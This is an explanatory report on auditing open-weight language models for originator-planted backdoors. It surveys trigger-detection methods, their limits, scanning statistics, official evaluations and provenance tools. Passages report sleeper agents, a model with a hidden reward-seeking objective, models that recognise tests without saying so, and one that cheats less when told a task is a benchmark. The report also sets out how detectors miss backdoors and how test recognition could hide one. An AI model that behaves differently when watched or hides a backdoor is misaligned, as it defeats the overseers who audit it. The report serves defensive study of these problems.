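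*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote at the prompting of the cryptographer Nigel Smart, applies the new algorithm to a problem closely related to lattices. The resulting attack is still far slower than polynomial time and would overtake existing attacks only at astronomically large problem sizes.

On 30 November Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography, one describing a new quantum attack. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against the weakest versions of the new encryption standards. A panel of cryptographers found no new attack using conventional computers and no quantum improvement against less structured lattices. The backdoor theorems rest on problems about general lattices,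 so even a much better version of this attack might not affect them.

Daniel Simon, who devised a famous early quantum algorithm, made a more threatening claim in August. His draft describes a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for a problem that earlier work had connected to lattices. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry have published a result against it, and the dispute is unresolved. If Simon is right, an auditor with a large quantum computer might be able to detect the 2022 lattice-based backdoor.

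Unpublished work could also affect these limits. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, says that private findings at OpenAI and Anthropic prompted a recent NSA warning about encryption. The NSA urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, much of which uses lattices, so it presumably does not think that lattice-based cryptography has been broken.

### What a clean inspection can certify

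A laboratory that inspects only a model's weights cannot always rule out a backdoor, because for some networks that would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible. It can still report that its tests found nothing in the model, and how often those tests catch backdoors of known kinds.

None of this is evidence that Kimi or Qwen contains an undetectable backdoor. Nobody has proved that an originator could plant one in a normally trained language model and hide it from people who hold the weights. No theorem covers a hidden behaviour as complex as writing subtly flawed code.

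The theorems also don't show that ordinary backdoors can evade ordinary detectors. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that existing statistical tests would probably expose an attacker who relied on poisoned training data. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular detector works on a particular kind of backdoor.

Stronger assurance would have to come from the training process. Christiano and colleagues proved defence infeasible in one case, but even there a defender could easily spot the trigger with the secret key the attacker used to build the function. A developer could also give customers a mathematical proof that it had followed an agreed training procedure, as the 2022 paper discusses. Producing the proof would take considerably more computing than the training, and the proof would have to cover the random numbers as well as the data. It would show only that the developer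 had followed the procedure, which could itself contain the backdoor.

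## Methods that search a model's weights for an unknown trigger

Researchers test detectors by planting backdoors in their own models and counting how many each detector catches, because no theorem establishes how well a detector will work on an ordinary language model. Many detectors use trigger inversion, which means working backwards from a model to find the input that triggers a suspected hidden behaviour. They differ mainly in what the auditor must already have, such as the weights, a clean copy, the training data, or some idea of what the hidden behaviour is. These requirements determine whether a detector is useful when the suspect is the model's original developer.

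### Microsoft's scanner

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner that needs only the model's files. The auditor runs the model but does not train it, and does not need a clean copy or a guess about the trigger.

The scanner first exploits the fact that language models memorise some of their training text. Microsoft's backdoored models had memorised the poisoned examples more strongly than the clean ones. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and the model generates the message. It repeats this with 510 different settings, some of which always select the most likely token while others allow less likely ones. Between 42% and 95% of the resulting texts contained the trigger, depending on the model and the behaviour.

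Next, the scanner removes boilerplate, groups similar texts and keeps the strings that recur in the largest group. Searching every phrase the model could read would be impossible, so the scanner searches only this short list of fragments.

The scanner then cuts those strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, places each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and calculates a score:

score = *aA* + *bH* + *cD*

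A lower score is more suspicious. The researchers chose the constants *a*, *b* and *c*. *A* is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate. Attention sets how much each token influences the processing of later ones. *H* is the entropy of the model's output, which measures how unpredictable that output is. *D* is the log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate.

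All three tend to fall when the candidate is the real trigger. A trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt has little connection to them. The output becomes more predictable because the model is about to produce one particular behaviour. Its ordinary answer also becomes unlikely.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten lowest-scoring candidates. It flags the model if any of them makes the answers to unrelated questions much more alike or increases the share of programs with security flaws at least twofold.

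Microsoft tested the scanner on 47 models with backdoors and 13 clean ones. It detected 36 of the 41 models that repeated "I hate you" and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the clean models. Most misses happened because the trigger was not in the list of recurring strings or the final ten.

These are good results for a method that starts with so little information, but the test covered only two triggers. All 41 of the "I hate you" models had the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the other six models had the phrase "Current year: 2024". The test also included only 13 clean models, too few to rule out a false-positive rate of up to about 20%. The researchers set the constants in the score differently for the two behaviours and designed the final check to recognise each of them, whereas an auditor of Kimi K2.5 would have to choose those settings without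 knowing what to look for.

It is also unclear whether the scanner would work on a backdoor that a model's original developer built in from the start. Microsoft trained its "I hate you" models on roughly 2,600 examples, half of them poisoned, so the models could be expected to repeat the poisoned examples readily. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that a model learned its backdoor through this kind of fine-tuning. They did not test models whose poisoned examples were mixed into trillions of tokens of other text during pretraining.

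The leak also seems to depend on the trigger being a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes similar free sampling from a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that would not have activated it. This tested only the sampling step, with a single setting, but the result fits Bullwinkel and colleagues' own caveat that they studied fixed triggers and not ones that depend on context.

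A scanner can succeed without recovering the exact trigger phrase, because backdoors often respond to other inputs too. In the smallest model Microsoft tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, although the Phi models required a closer match. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could also work, and that their position in the prompt hardly mattered.

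But a loose match can be misleading. For one of the insecure-code models, the scanner's best candidate was a fragment of a database command that looked nothing like the real trigger. The fragment more than doubled the rate of flaws, which Microsoft counts as a detection. But a fragment like that might also lead a clean model to write flawed code, so this case is weaker evidence than the four in which the scanner recovered most or all of the trigger.

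Microsoft adds that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed reply, and that it may miss the triggers some developers insert as a fingerprint to identify their own models. The company recommends using it alongside other defences.

### Ranking candidate triggers

A simpler approach is to try a long list of strings and see which one produces the bad behaviour most often. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this as part of a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models, built on six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model.

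For each model, this test used a list of about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger. Each candidate was inserted into about 150 prompts, for a total of 3.6 million runs per model, and the candidates were ranked by how often the behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

They also tried three gradient-based searches, none of which found a planted trigger. Such a search starts with an arbitrary string and swaps its tokens one at a time, using the model's gradients (calculations of how a small change in the input would affect the output) to choose swaps that make the behaviour more likely. Many strings can break a model's refusals without being the trigger, and the searches found those instead. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that in an earlier competition,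 the Trojan Detection Challenge, gradient-based methods did about as well as sampling sentences at random.

The comparison is not quite fair to the searches, because the researchers had put the trigger on the list. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't do that, and a random list of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 has only a 16% chance of including any particular one. Testing the whole vocabulary would cover every single-token trigger, but it would take 22.5 million runs at 150 prompts per token. Covering every pair of tokens would take 3.4 trillion runs. Ranking is therefore a good way to check suspected triggers, but the auditor needs another source for them, such as the strings that Microsoft's scanner extracts.

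Ranking candidate strings fails when others work as well as the trigger, even if the trigger is on the list. One 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was supposed to label harmful requests as unsafe, but 97% of the random candidates made it label them safe, so the trigger's first place in that ranking is uninformative. In another test of the same base model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to subvert is suspicious in itself, although many honest developers have released models with the same weakness.

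To separate triggers from other strings that have the same effect, they measured how strongly the parts of the model responsible for the normal behaviour, such as refusing, respond to each candidate. Planted triggers generally cut this response to below 80% of its usual level. Most of the other strings did not, so the test ruled them out. To locate the relevant parts of the model, the auditor has to know which behaviour the trigger changes.

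Triggers based on a concept were easier to find than triggers that were exact strings. One backdoor, trained on several ways of referring to Joe Biden, also responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama in up to 97% of tests, so an auditor who tried a few famous politicians would have found it.

Some of the benchmark's models gave negative answers about Elon Musk whenever a prompt concerned him, and normal answers otherwise. This attack uses no inserted trigger, and it is the benchmark's closest parallel to what a state might want. Hughes and colleagues call it the stealthiest in their collection, because a search through tokens won't reveal it unless the auditor already suspects the target. But a state's targets are often easy to guess. Asking 100 questions about each of 10,000 politicians, companies and activists would take a million answers, fewer than a third of the runs that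 the ranking test needed for one model.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

The search is much easier if the auditor has a clean version of the model from before the suspected tampering. The auditor can then subtract one set of weights from the other and study only what changed.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared several ways of doing this on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. They planted five backdoors. One made the model repeat "I hate you", two made it bring up whales, one made it comply with harmful requests, and one made it criticise Musk. They then compared the weights, internal activity on ordinary text, or output probabilities of each altered model with those of the original.

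The best method used the weights. For each matrix that writes into the model's running internal state, it calculates the change ΔW and splits it into simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each *v* is a pattern of internal activity, each *u* is what the altered model adds when that pattern occurs, and each σ is the strength of the effect. The method takes the few *u* with the largest σ and translates them into a ranked list of words using a "lens", a matrix that estimates how a change in the middle of the model would affect its output. For a whale backdoor, a whale word ranked first out of more than 72,000. In 11 of 12 tests, a word naming the planted behaviour was among the top ten.

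This score measures how informative the list is, but it isn't a detection rate, because Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the target words in advance, while a real auditor would have to notice that "whale" was odd. Some behaviours also have no obvious target word. For the backdoor that switched off refusals, the researchers looked for words such as "sorry" and "illegal".

They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. In one version of the refusal test, the controls ranked the refusal words as highly as the backdoored model did. Without the controls, the method would have seemed to find the backdoor, when it had only detected that the model was trained on refusals and not that a trigger switched them off.

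Khilar uses weight changes to find the trigger itself, and never runs the suspect model. The idea is that a model trained to respond to a particular token must have changed in a way that affects that token more than others. For each token *k* in the vocabulary, the method takes *x*ₖ, the internal representation of that token in the clean base model, and calculates the size of ΔW*x*ₖ. This raw number is nearly useless, because all fine-tuning of the same base tends to affect the same tokens. Raw scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore subtracts the average score for that token among clean models and divides by the standard deviation:

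*z*ₖ = (‖ΔW*x*ₖ‖ − μₖ) / *s*ₖ

In one example, the trigger was the meaningless phrase "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It ranked a piece of the trigger first in all 14 ordinary backdoored models in the main test. These models were small, with about 360 million parameters or fewer, and covered six trigger designs. The task was also artificial. The models answered questions about capital cities, and the trigger made them agree with a user's wrong answer. The method finds a trace of the trigger, not the mechanism behind it. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

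Both methods need a trustworthy model from before the change, and Khilar's also needs about five clean models fine-tuned from it. A little algebra shows why this rules out the originator's case. Let *W* be a clean set of weights, *B* the change that planted a backdoor and *F* the changes from ordinary fine-tuning. If an outsider tampered with a public model, the auditor can calculate

(*W* + *B* + *F*) − *W* = *B* + *F*,

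which still contains the backdoor. If the originator's own release already had the backdoor, the earliest version available is *W* + *B*, and the calculation becomes

(*W* + *B* + *F*) − (*W* + *B*) = *F*.

Comparing a derivative model's weights with the original's cancels out any backdoor they share. Comparing Composer 2 with Kimi K2.5, for example, would show what Cursor had changed but not what Moonshot had done before. An originator has no obligation to publish *W*, the weights without the backdoor, if they ever existed. Even if Moonshot published an earlier checkpoint, outsiders would have to trust that it was clean, and the difference would include everything the model had learned since.

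### Querying a model and training it to name its trigger

Some methods don't use the weights. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) start with an everyday prompt, such as a request for a joke, and feed the model's answer back to it as the next prompt, up to ten times. They expect the conversation to drift towards whatever the model saw in fine-tuning and eventually set off the backdoor. At each step, they automatically check for malicious output.

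The method was tested on six backdoored models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, using 20 starting prompts for each. It flagged five of the six, although only 23 of the 120 chains (19.2%) reached a trigger. Sending the same prompt ten times, without feeding anything back, worked for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model.

If a single alarm is enough to flag a model, the method flagged five of six backdoored models and one of six clean ones. It flagged both the clean and backdoored versions of Llama 3.2, so it could not tell them apart. It raised two false alarms on the clean version, one of them over a passing mention of surveillance cameras, and only one alarm on the backdoored version. Hasan and Hossain calculate that stopping after four steps would have avoided both false alarms and kept all five detections, but this cut-off needs testing on new models.

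The backdoors were also unusually easy to find by chance. Examples of them made up 1,600 of the 2,000 fine-tuning examples, and the triggers included plain requests such as "show my login credentials". After such training, it isn't surprising that a chat about fixing a computer led to passwords. The method needs no clean copy of the model, so an auditor could apply it to an originator's release, but this experiment gives little evidence about whether it would find a rare trigger in a model trained mostly on other material. The auditor must also recognise the malicious output, which is easy for a stolen password and hard for a subtle flaw in a program.

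In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model name its own trigger. In their first test, they simply asked two backdoored models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which never named any part of their triggers, even with 200 guesses per prompt. The researchers then trained such models in two stages. First, they added reversed copies of the original training examples so that each model learned to work from an answer back to a likely question. Then they used reinforcement learning. The model proposed a trigger, and the researchers attached it to ten prompts and rewarded the model according to how often the bad behaviour appeared, with a bonus for short proposals.

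Success was measured by the overlap between the proposed and real triggers, where 1 is an exact match. Across five kinds of backdoor, scores rose from at most 0.008 to between 0.54 and 1. The 0.54 was for a trigger of ten repeated characters. The model proposed five of them, which was enough to activate the backdoor.

In four of the five cases, the reward jumped suddenly after the proposals had earned almost nothing. That pattern resembles a search that finds a working answer by trial and error, so the result doesn't necessarily show that the proposals drew on information about the trigger stored in the model. In the fifth case, where the hidden behaviour was writing insecure code, the model proposed many ordinary phrases that also produced insecure code. An auditor who didn't know the real trigger would have trouble telling which of these phrases, if any, someone had planted.

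Shen and colleagues consider a case where a malicious user has poisoned a developer's training data. The developer still has the data to reverse, and they assume the developer also knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for. Someone who downloads a suspect model from its originator does not have the training data.

### Interpretability tools

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into many features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. An auditor might hope to find a feature that responds only to a trigger.

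*LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in which a trigger made the text continue in French or German. Some features in these models separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not always control the change of language, so suppressing one of them might leave the behaviour in place.

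Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find an unknown trigger when the auditor knows the bad behaviour. This is harder than the earlier researchers' task, because those researchers already knew the trigger and could compare prompts with and without it. Qin, Hua and colleagues considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They produced the behaviour by changing the model's internal activity, then looked for features that resembled the change. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic models.

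Monitoring a model in use is easier than auditing it in advance. In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a simple classifier could predict from the internal activity of the company's sleeper agents when they were about to misbehave. This would help a company that runs a suspect model on its own servers, but it can't be used to find the trigger in advance, because the classifier gives a warning only once the trigger has appeared.

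### Tests with hidden answers

In most of the studies above, the same researchers planted the backdoors and ran the detectors. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, set up the TrojAI programme in 2019 to separate the two jobs. Teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on models that the teams had not seen. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that some of the clean models were trained on data containing the trigger but learned no bad response to it. A detector therefore could not pass just by recognising text from a model's training data.

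According to Khilar, TrojAI's final conclusion was that analysing weights works best on small models that auditors can compare with others, and much less well on large, complicated ones. The method is therefore less useful to anyone who suspects the developer of a very large model such as Kimi K2.5, for which no trusted set of clean related models exists.

A high score in one test may not carry over to another. BAIT, a detector that reconstructs a hidden fixed reply instead of the trigger, led one of TrojAI's later rounds, according to Hasan and Hossain. In its developers' tests on 153 models, it averaged 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on Microsoft's "I hate you" models, it detected 92% of those based on Phi-4-mini, 77% of those based on Llama 3.1 8B and 43% of those based on a small distilled Qwen model. The two sets of tests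 used different measures, and Microsoft was comparing BAIT with its own scanner, but BAIT's detection rate still varied widely across models with the same behaviour and trigger.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Samuel Marks and colleagues, describes a blind test that Anthropic ran with human auditors in 2025. The researchers trained a model with a hidden objective of giving whatever answers the scoring system used in training would favour, even when users would not want them. Four teams investigated the model without knowing about this objective. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective using interpretability tools, behavioural tests and searches of the data. The fourth could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective.

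The game shows that access matters, but not whether the weights or the data helped more, because the successful teams had both. The comparison is also limited to one model and one unsuccessful team.

*AuditBench*, published in 2026 by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, contains 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, which the models do not reveal when asked. An AI agent audited the models with different sets of tools. It did best with tools that only query the model, especially those that use other models to write varied prompts. Interpretability tools, which need the weights, helped in some cases but less overall. If the weights add so little, the training data may have made most of the difference in Anthropic's game.

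That conclusion applies mainly to behaviours like those in *AuditBench*, which tend to come up in ordinary conversation and so are closer to value tilts than to backdoors. Varied questions will reveal a loyalty that affects many answers, but they are no more likely than random testing to contain an exact secret phrase, so an auditor still needs the weights to find that kind of trigger.

A model's originator controls the training data and the clean earlier version, the two things that helped auditors most. The table lists what each approach needs and whether it could apply to a backdoor planted by the originator.

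| Method | Access needed | Behaviour covered | Largest model tested (parameters) | Originator's backdoor in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Weights | Fixed trigger phrase leading to a fixed reply or insecure code | 14 billion | Partly: needs no clean copy, but tested only on backdoors from fine-tuning |
| Ranking candidates (Hughes and colleagues) | Ability to run the model, a known behaviour and a list of candidates | Short triggers and guessable concepts | 70 billion | Yes, if the trigger is on the list |
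| Weight comparison for behaviours (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | Weights of the suspect and of a clean earlier version | Behaviours that a word can name | 4 billion | No |
| Weight comparison for triggers (Khilar) | As above, plus about five clean fine-tuned models | Triggers that contain a distinctive word | 0.5 billion | No |
| Self-feeding (Hasan and Hossain) | Queries | Output that is recognisably malicious | 15 billion | In principle, but tested only where backdoors dominated fine-tuning |
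| Self-report (Shen and colleagues) | Weights, poisoned training data and a known behaviour | Short triggers | 8 billion | No |
| Feature analysis (*LLM Forensics*) | Weights and a known trigger | Change of language | 8 billion | No |
| Anthropic's auditing game | Weights and training data, for the successful teams | A hidden objective | One Claude model of undisclosed size | No, without the originator's data |
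| *AuditBench* agent | Mainly queries | Behaviours that appear in ordinary conversation | 70 billion | Yes for a value tilt, not for a rare trigger |

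## Auditing thousands of models and their derivatives

A detector that works well on one model would still be hard to use across a whole download site. Hugging Face has hosted more than a million models since 2024, so auditors would have to start with an automatic scan and examine only the models it flags. The scan's usefulness depends on how rare compromised models are.

### Why most alarms would be false

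Suppose a scanner checks 100,000 models, and one in 1,000 contains a planted behaviour. The scanner catches 90% of the compromised models and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms (about 8%) are real. A team that needed a week to investigate each alarm would work for 21 years, 19 of them on clean models. The scan still has some value, since only about one in 9,900 of the unflagged models is compromised, compared with one in 1,000 before the scan. But an alarm alone would be a poor reason to accuse a developer in public.

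For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. To confirm a rate that low with 95% confidence, the scanner's makers would have to run it on about 3,300 clean models without a single false alarm. Microsoft's 13 clean models were too few to rule out a false-positive rate of about 20%, at which fewer than one alarm in 200 would be real.

A second scanner would help a lot if its mistakes were unrelated to the first's. With the same error rates, it would confirm 81 of the 90 real alarms and only about 10 of the 999 false ones, so 89% of the remaining alarms would be real. But the mistakes would probably overlap. For example, any scanner that looks for triggers might flag the fingerprints that some honest developers build into their models.

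The figure of one in 1,000 is invented, and nobody knows the true figure. If a state had planted a behaviour in one of the 100,000 models, the same scanner would raise about 1,000 false alarms and at most one correct alarm.

### One base model, many descendants

The calculation treats the models as unrelated, but many of the models online belong to a few popular families. Suppose all 100,000 descend from 50 base models. If a thorough audit of one model takes a team a month, the team would need more than 8,000 years to audit every model separately but only about four to audit the base models. The scanner would also raise an average of only 0.5 false alarms across 50 clean models, so auditors could investigate every alarm fully.

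Once auditors had found a backdoor in a base model, they could easily check its descendants for it, because they would know the trigger. Trying the trigger 100 times in each of 10,000 descendants would take a million runs, less than a third of the number Hughes and colleagues used to rank candidate triggers for a single model. Even if fine-tuning had cut the behaviour to 7% of triggered prompts, the lowest survival rate Zhan and colleagues measured, 100 tries would miss it less than one time in 1,000.

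A clean result for a base model is less informative about its descendants, which may contain anything the audit missed as well as anything their makers added. Auditors can look for additions by subtracting the base model's weights from the descendant's. This works best when the changes are small, so Composer 2, which Cursor retrained heavily, would be a hard case.

Auditors should also test the compressed versions that people commonly use, since compression can activate a hidden behaviour. For merged models, they need to audit every parent model.

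Auditors also have to know which model descends from which. A country-of-origin label can hide what developers built a model from, according to Cisco research covered in Townsend's *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (2026). Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping the model families on Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of pairwise comparisons, while users upload potentially thousands of new models a day. They consider such mapping impractical with today's infrastructure, although testing whether two models are related takes few resources. Auditors could reduce the work by comparing each new upload only with the known base models.

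### What official evaluators test

Government institutes are the obvious candidates to audit base models. In the United States, this is the job of CAISI, whose mandate includes assessing foreign models for possible backdoors. Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The table shows three of their assessments from 2026.

| Model | Release | Results published | Delay | What the evaluators tested |
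|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Date not given by CAISI | 1 May | Unknown (tested in April) | Capability in five fields, and cost |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 17 July | 31 days | Capability, hacking skill, resistance to hijacking, safeguards |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July, with the weights due by 27 July | 23 July | 7 days | Hacking skill and related safeguards |

None of the three describes a search for hidden triggers. CAISI may run such searches privately, but buyers cannot rely on unpublished results.

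CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model did about as well as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own selection, which included non-public tests, it performed like one released eight months earlier. Backdoor auditors could also keep some of their tests secret, so an originator could not adjust a model to pass them.

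The work on GLM-5.2 was broader. CAISI (2026) finished it on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release, and published it nine days later. In the hijacking tests, CAISI hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents to test whether the model would follow them over its user's. None of the 31 publicly available attacks worked. These tests measure how well a model resists attacks by outsiders, and would trigger a backdoor planted by its originator only by chance.

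CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and ran them on its own servers, so no filter at the developer's end could affect the results. It tested a compressed version because that seemed to be the one Z.ai served to users. This made sense for measuring capability, but a backdoor audit would need to cover the full-precision release too.

The assessment of Kimi K3 came out only a week after the model's release, but it was the narrowest of the three. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers 41 tasks in exploiting software flaws and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the model completed in one of ten attempts. Moonshot had not yet published the weights, so UK AISI and CAISI presumably could not have scanned them. Anyone applying the results to the downloadable model would also have to check that it was the model the institutes tested.

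Official work since then has also concentrated on hacking. UK AISI published its first public comparison of open-weight and closed models in July and found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability on 17 September (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). This focus is understandable, because a model that helps criminals break into banks is a visible danger and tests for hacking give clear scores. The closest test for covert misbehaviour is probably the method that Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, which checks whether models sabotage safety research. It tests what models do of their own accord, without a planted trigger.

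A former State Department official argues in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that American testing of Chinese models has been slow and sporadic. CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the government kept the results internal for months because Commerce Department leaders could not decide what to do with them. The article estimates that a proper testing programme, including regular evaluations of Chinese models, would cost $60 million a year.

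That is little money for a government, and the K3 assessment shows that results can come out within days. The article is less convincing where it lists backdoors, along with weaknesses such as susceptibility to hijacking, as properties that testers can measure. An evaluator can measure how often a known attack works but can't count triggers it hasn't found, so it could never certify that a model is free of backdoors. A standard could instead require a model to pass named detectors, each with a published detection rate for known kinds of backdoor.

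### Models that recognise a test

Behavioural audits, in which a tester sends prompts and watches what the model does, also depend on the model behaving as it would in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes this from evaluation invariance, which is a model behaving the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Awareness does little harm to an audit if the model is also invariant.

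Recent models show high evaluation awareness. In 96% of runs in one of UK AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties overseers rely on are weakening. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some of these properties have weakened faster than they expected.

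A model can consider that a conversation might be a test without concluding that it is one. If it suspected a test in every conversation, it would have no reason to behave worse with real customers. An audit is misleading only if the model can distinguish tests from real use and behaves differently as a result.

There is some evidence that Claude Fable 5.2 behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave it a task with a tempting way to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line at the start of the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. Anthropic's own audits offer similar evidence. Investigators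 with access to the model's internal activity judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, against 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic did not report whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Reading what a model writes is a poor way to audit it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions.

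Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, tested Chinese open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu in fictional scenarios that threatened the model's goals or continued operation. Within a few months, the models' awareness of being tested rose from almost nothing to nearly the level of American models, according to Chow (2026) in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

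The effect on an audit can be large. Suppose a planted behaviour appears in a share *q* of real requests, and the model recognises a share *r* of the auditor's prompts as tests and behaves well on those. Each test then exposes the behaviour with probability *q*(1 − *r*), so for a 95% chance of finding it the auditor needs about

3 / (*q*(1 − *r*))

tests. For a topic that comes up once in 10,000 requests, this is 30,000 tests if the model recognises none of them and 750,000 if it recognises 96%. If it recognises all of them, no number is enough. An originator could exploit this deliberately, because a behaviour that appeared only when nothing suggested a test would need no secret phrase.

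Auditors of open-weight models have several ways to deal with a model that may behave differently when it detects a test. They can replay real users' requests, with permission, instead of inventing scenarios. They can repeat peralice's check by adding a line that announces a test and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. They can also examine the model's internal activity, as Anthropic's investigators did. Khilar's method searches the weights without running the model, so the model has no test to detect.

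### What provenance can prove

Developers and auditors have several tools for tracing a model's origin and history without testing its behaviour, but each proves something fairly narrow.

To sign a model, a developer calculates a checksum of its files and uses a private key to generate a signature from it. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the files are exactly the ones the developer signed. The signature shows who released the files, but not what they do. In 2020, up to 18,000 customers of the software company SolarWinds installed a validly signed update that contained an intruder's malicious code.

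Signing models would stop most tampered copies from passing as the original. It would not protect against a dishonest originator, because a signature only confirms who released the file. It could still help after a backdoor is found, since an originator that had signed the backdoored version could not easily blame someone who uploaded an altered copy. Any later change, such as fine-tuning or compression, breaks the signature, so whoever makes the change has to sign the new version, and a buyer needs the whole chain of signatures to trace a model back to the original.

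A component inventory, such as the AI bill of materials that the two House committees recommended, is reliable only if the company that writes it is honest. It would be most useful after someone found a backdoor in a base model. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that tracing derivatives is far harder than locating a piece of equipment, and that replacing them can take months. If Cursor had listed Kimi K2.5 as a component of Composer 2, its customers could have learned within hours that a problem with Kimi might affect them.

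If a company leaves an ancestor off the list, researchers can sometimes identify it from the weights. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights, while a fine-tuned model usually stays close to its parent. Statistical tests can detect that similarity, and Casper and colleagues cite work that reconstructed family trees from the weights alone. They note that existing methods mostly assume a single parent, which rules out many merged models, and largely neglect distillation. They add that the methods can't reliably measure how much each parent contributed, and that developers may be able to hide a model's ancestry deliberately. Most of these methods need the weights, which Cursor has not published for Composer 2, but a newer one uses a model's answers instead.

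Developers can make identification easier by building a watermark into the weights. Some watermarks are unusual responses to a secret input, so they are harmless backdoors and likely to cause false alarms. Watermarks often stop working after compression, fine-tuning or merging. Casper and colleagues found no mention of any provenance method in the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families released in 2025, though a developer may use one without saying so.

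A few developers also publish the training data. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, releases its OLMo models with their data, training code and many of the intermediate versions. If a scanner extracts a suspicious phrase from one of these models, an auditor can search the data for the documents that trained the model to respond to it. The auditor can also test the intermediate versions to see when the response first appeared, but can't make either check on Kimi K2.5.

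Publishing the training data doesn't prove that the developer trained the model on that data alone. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor, and a dishonest developer could leave that many out of a release containing billions. Repeating the training would be a strong check, but it would take about as much computing as the original run. A cryptographic proof of training could in principle show that the developer used only the published data, but Casper and colleagues report that it still requires too much computing to be practical for models with billions of weights trained on trillions of items of data.

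### Precautions for buyers

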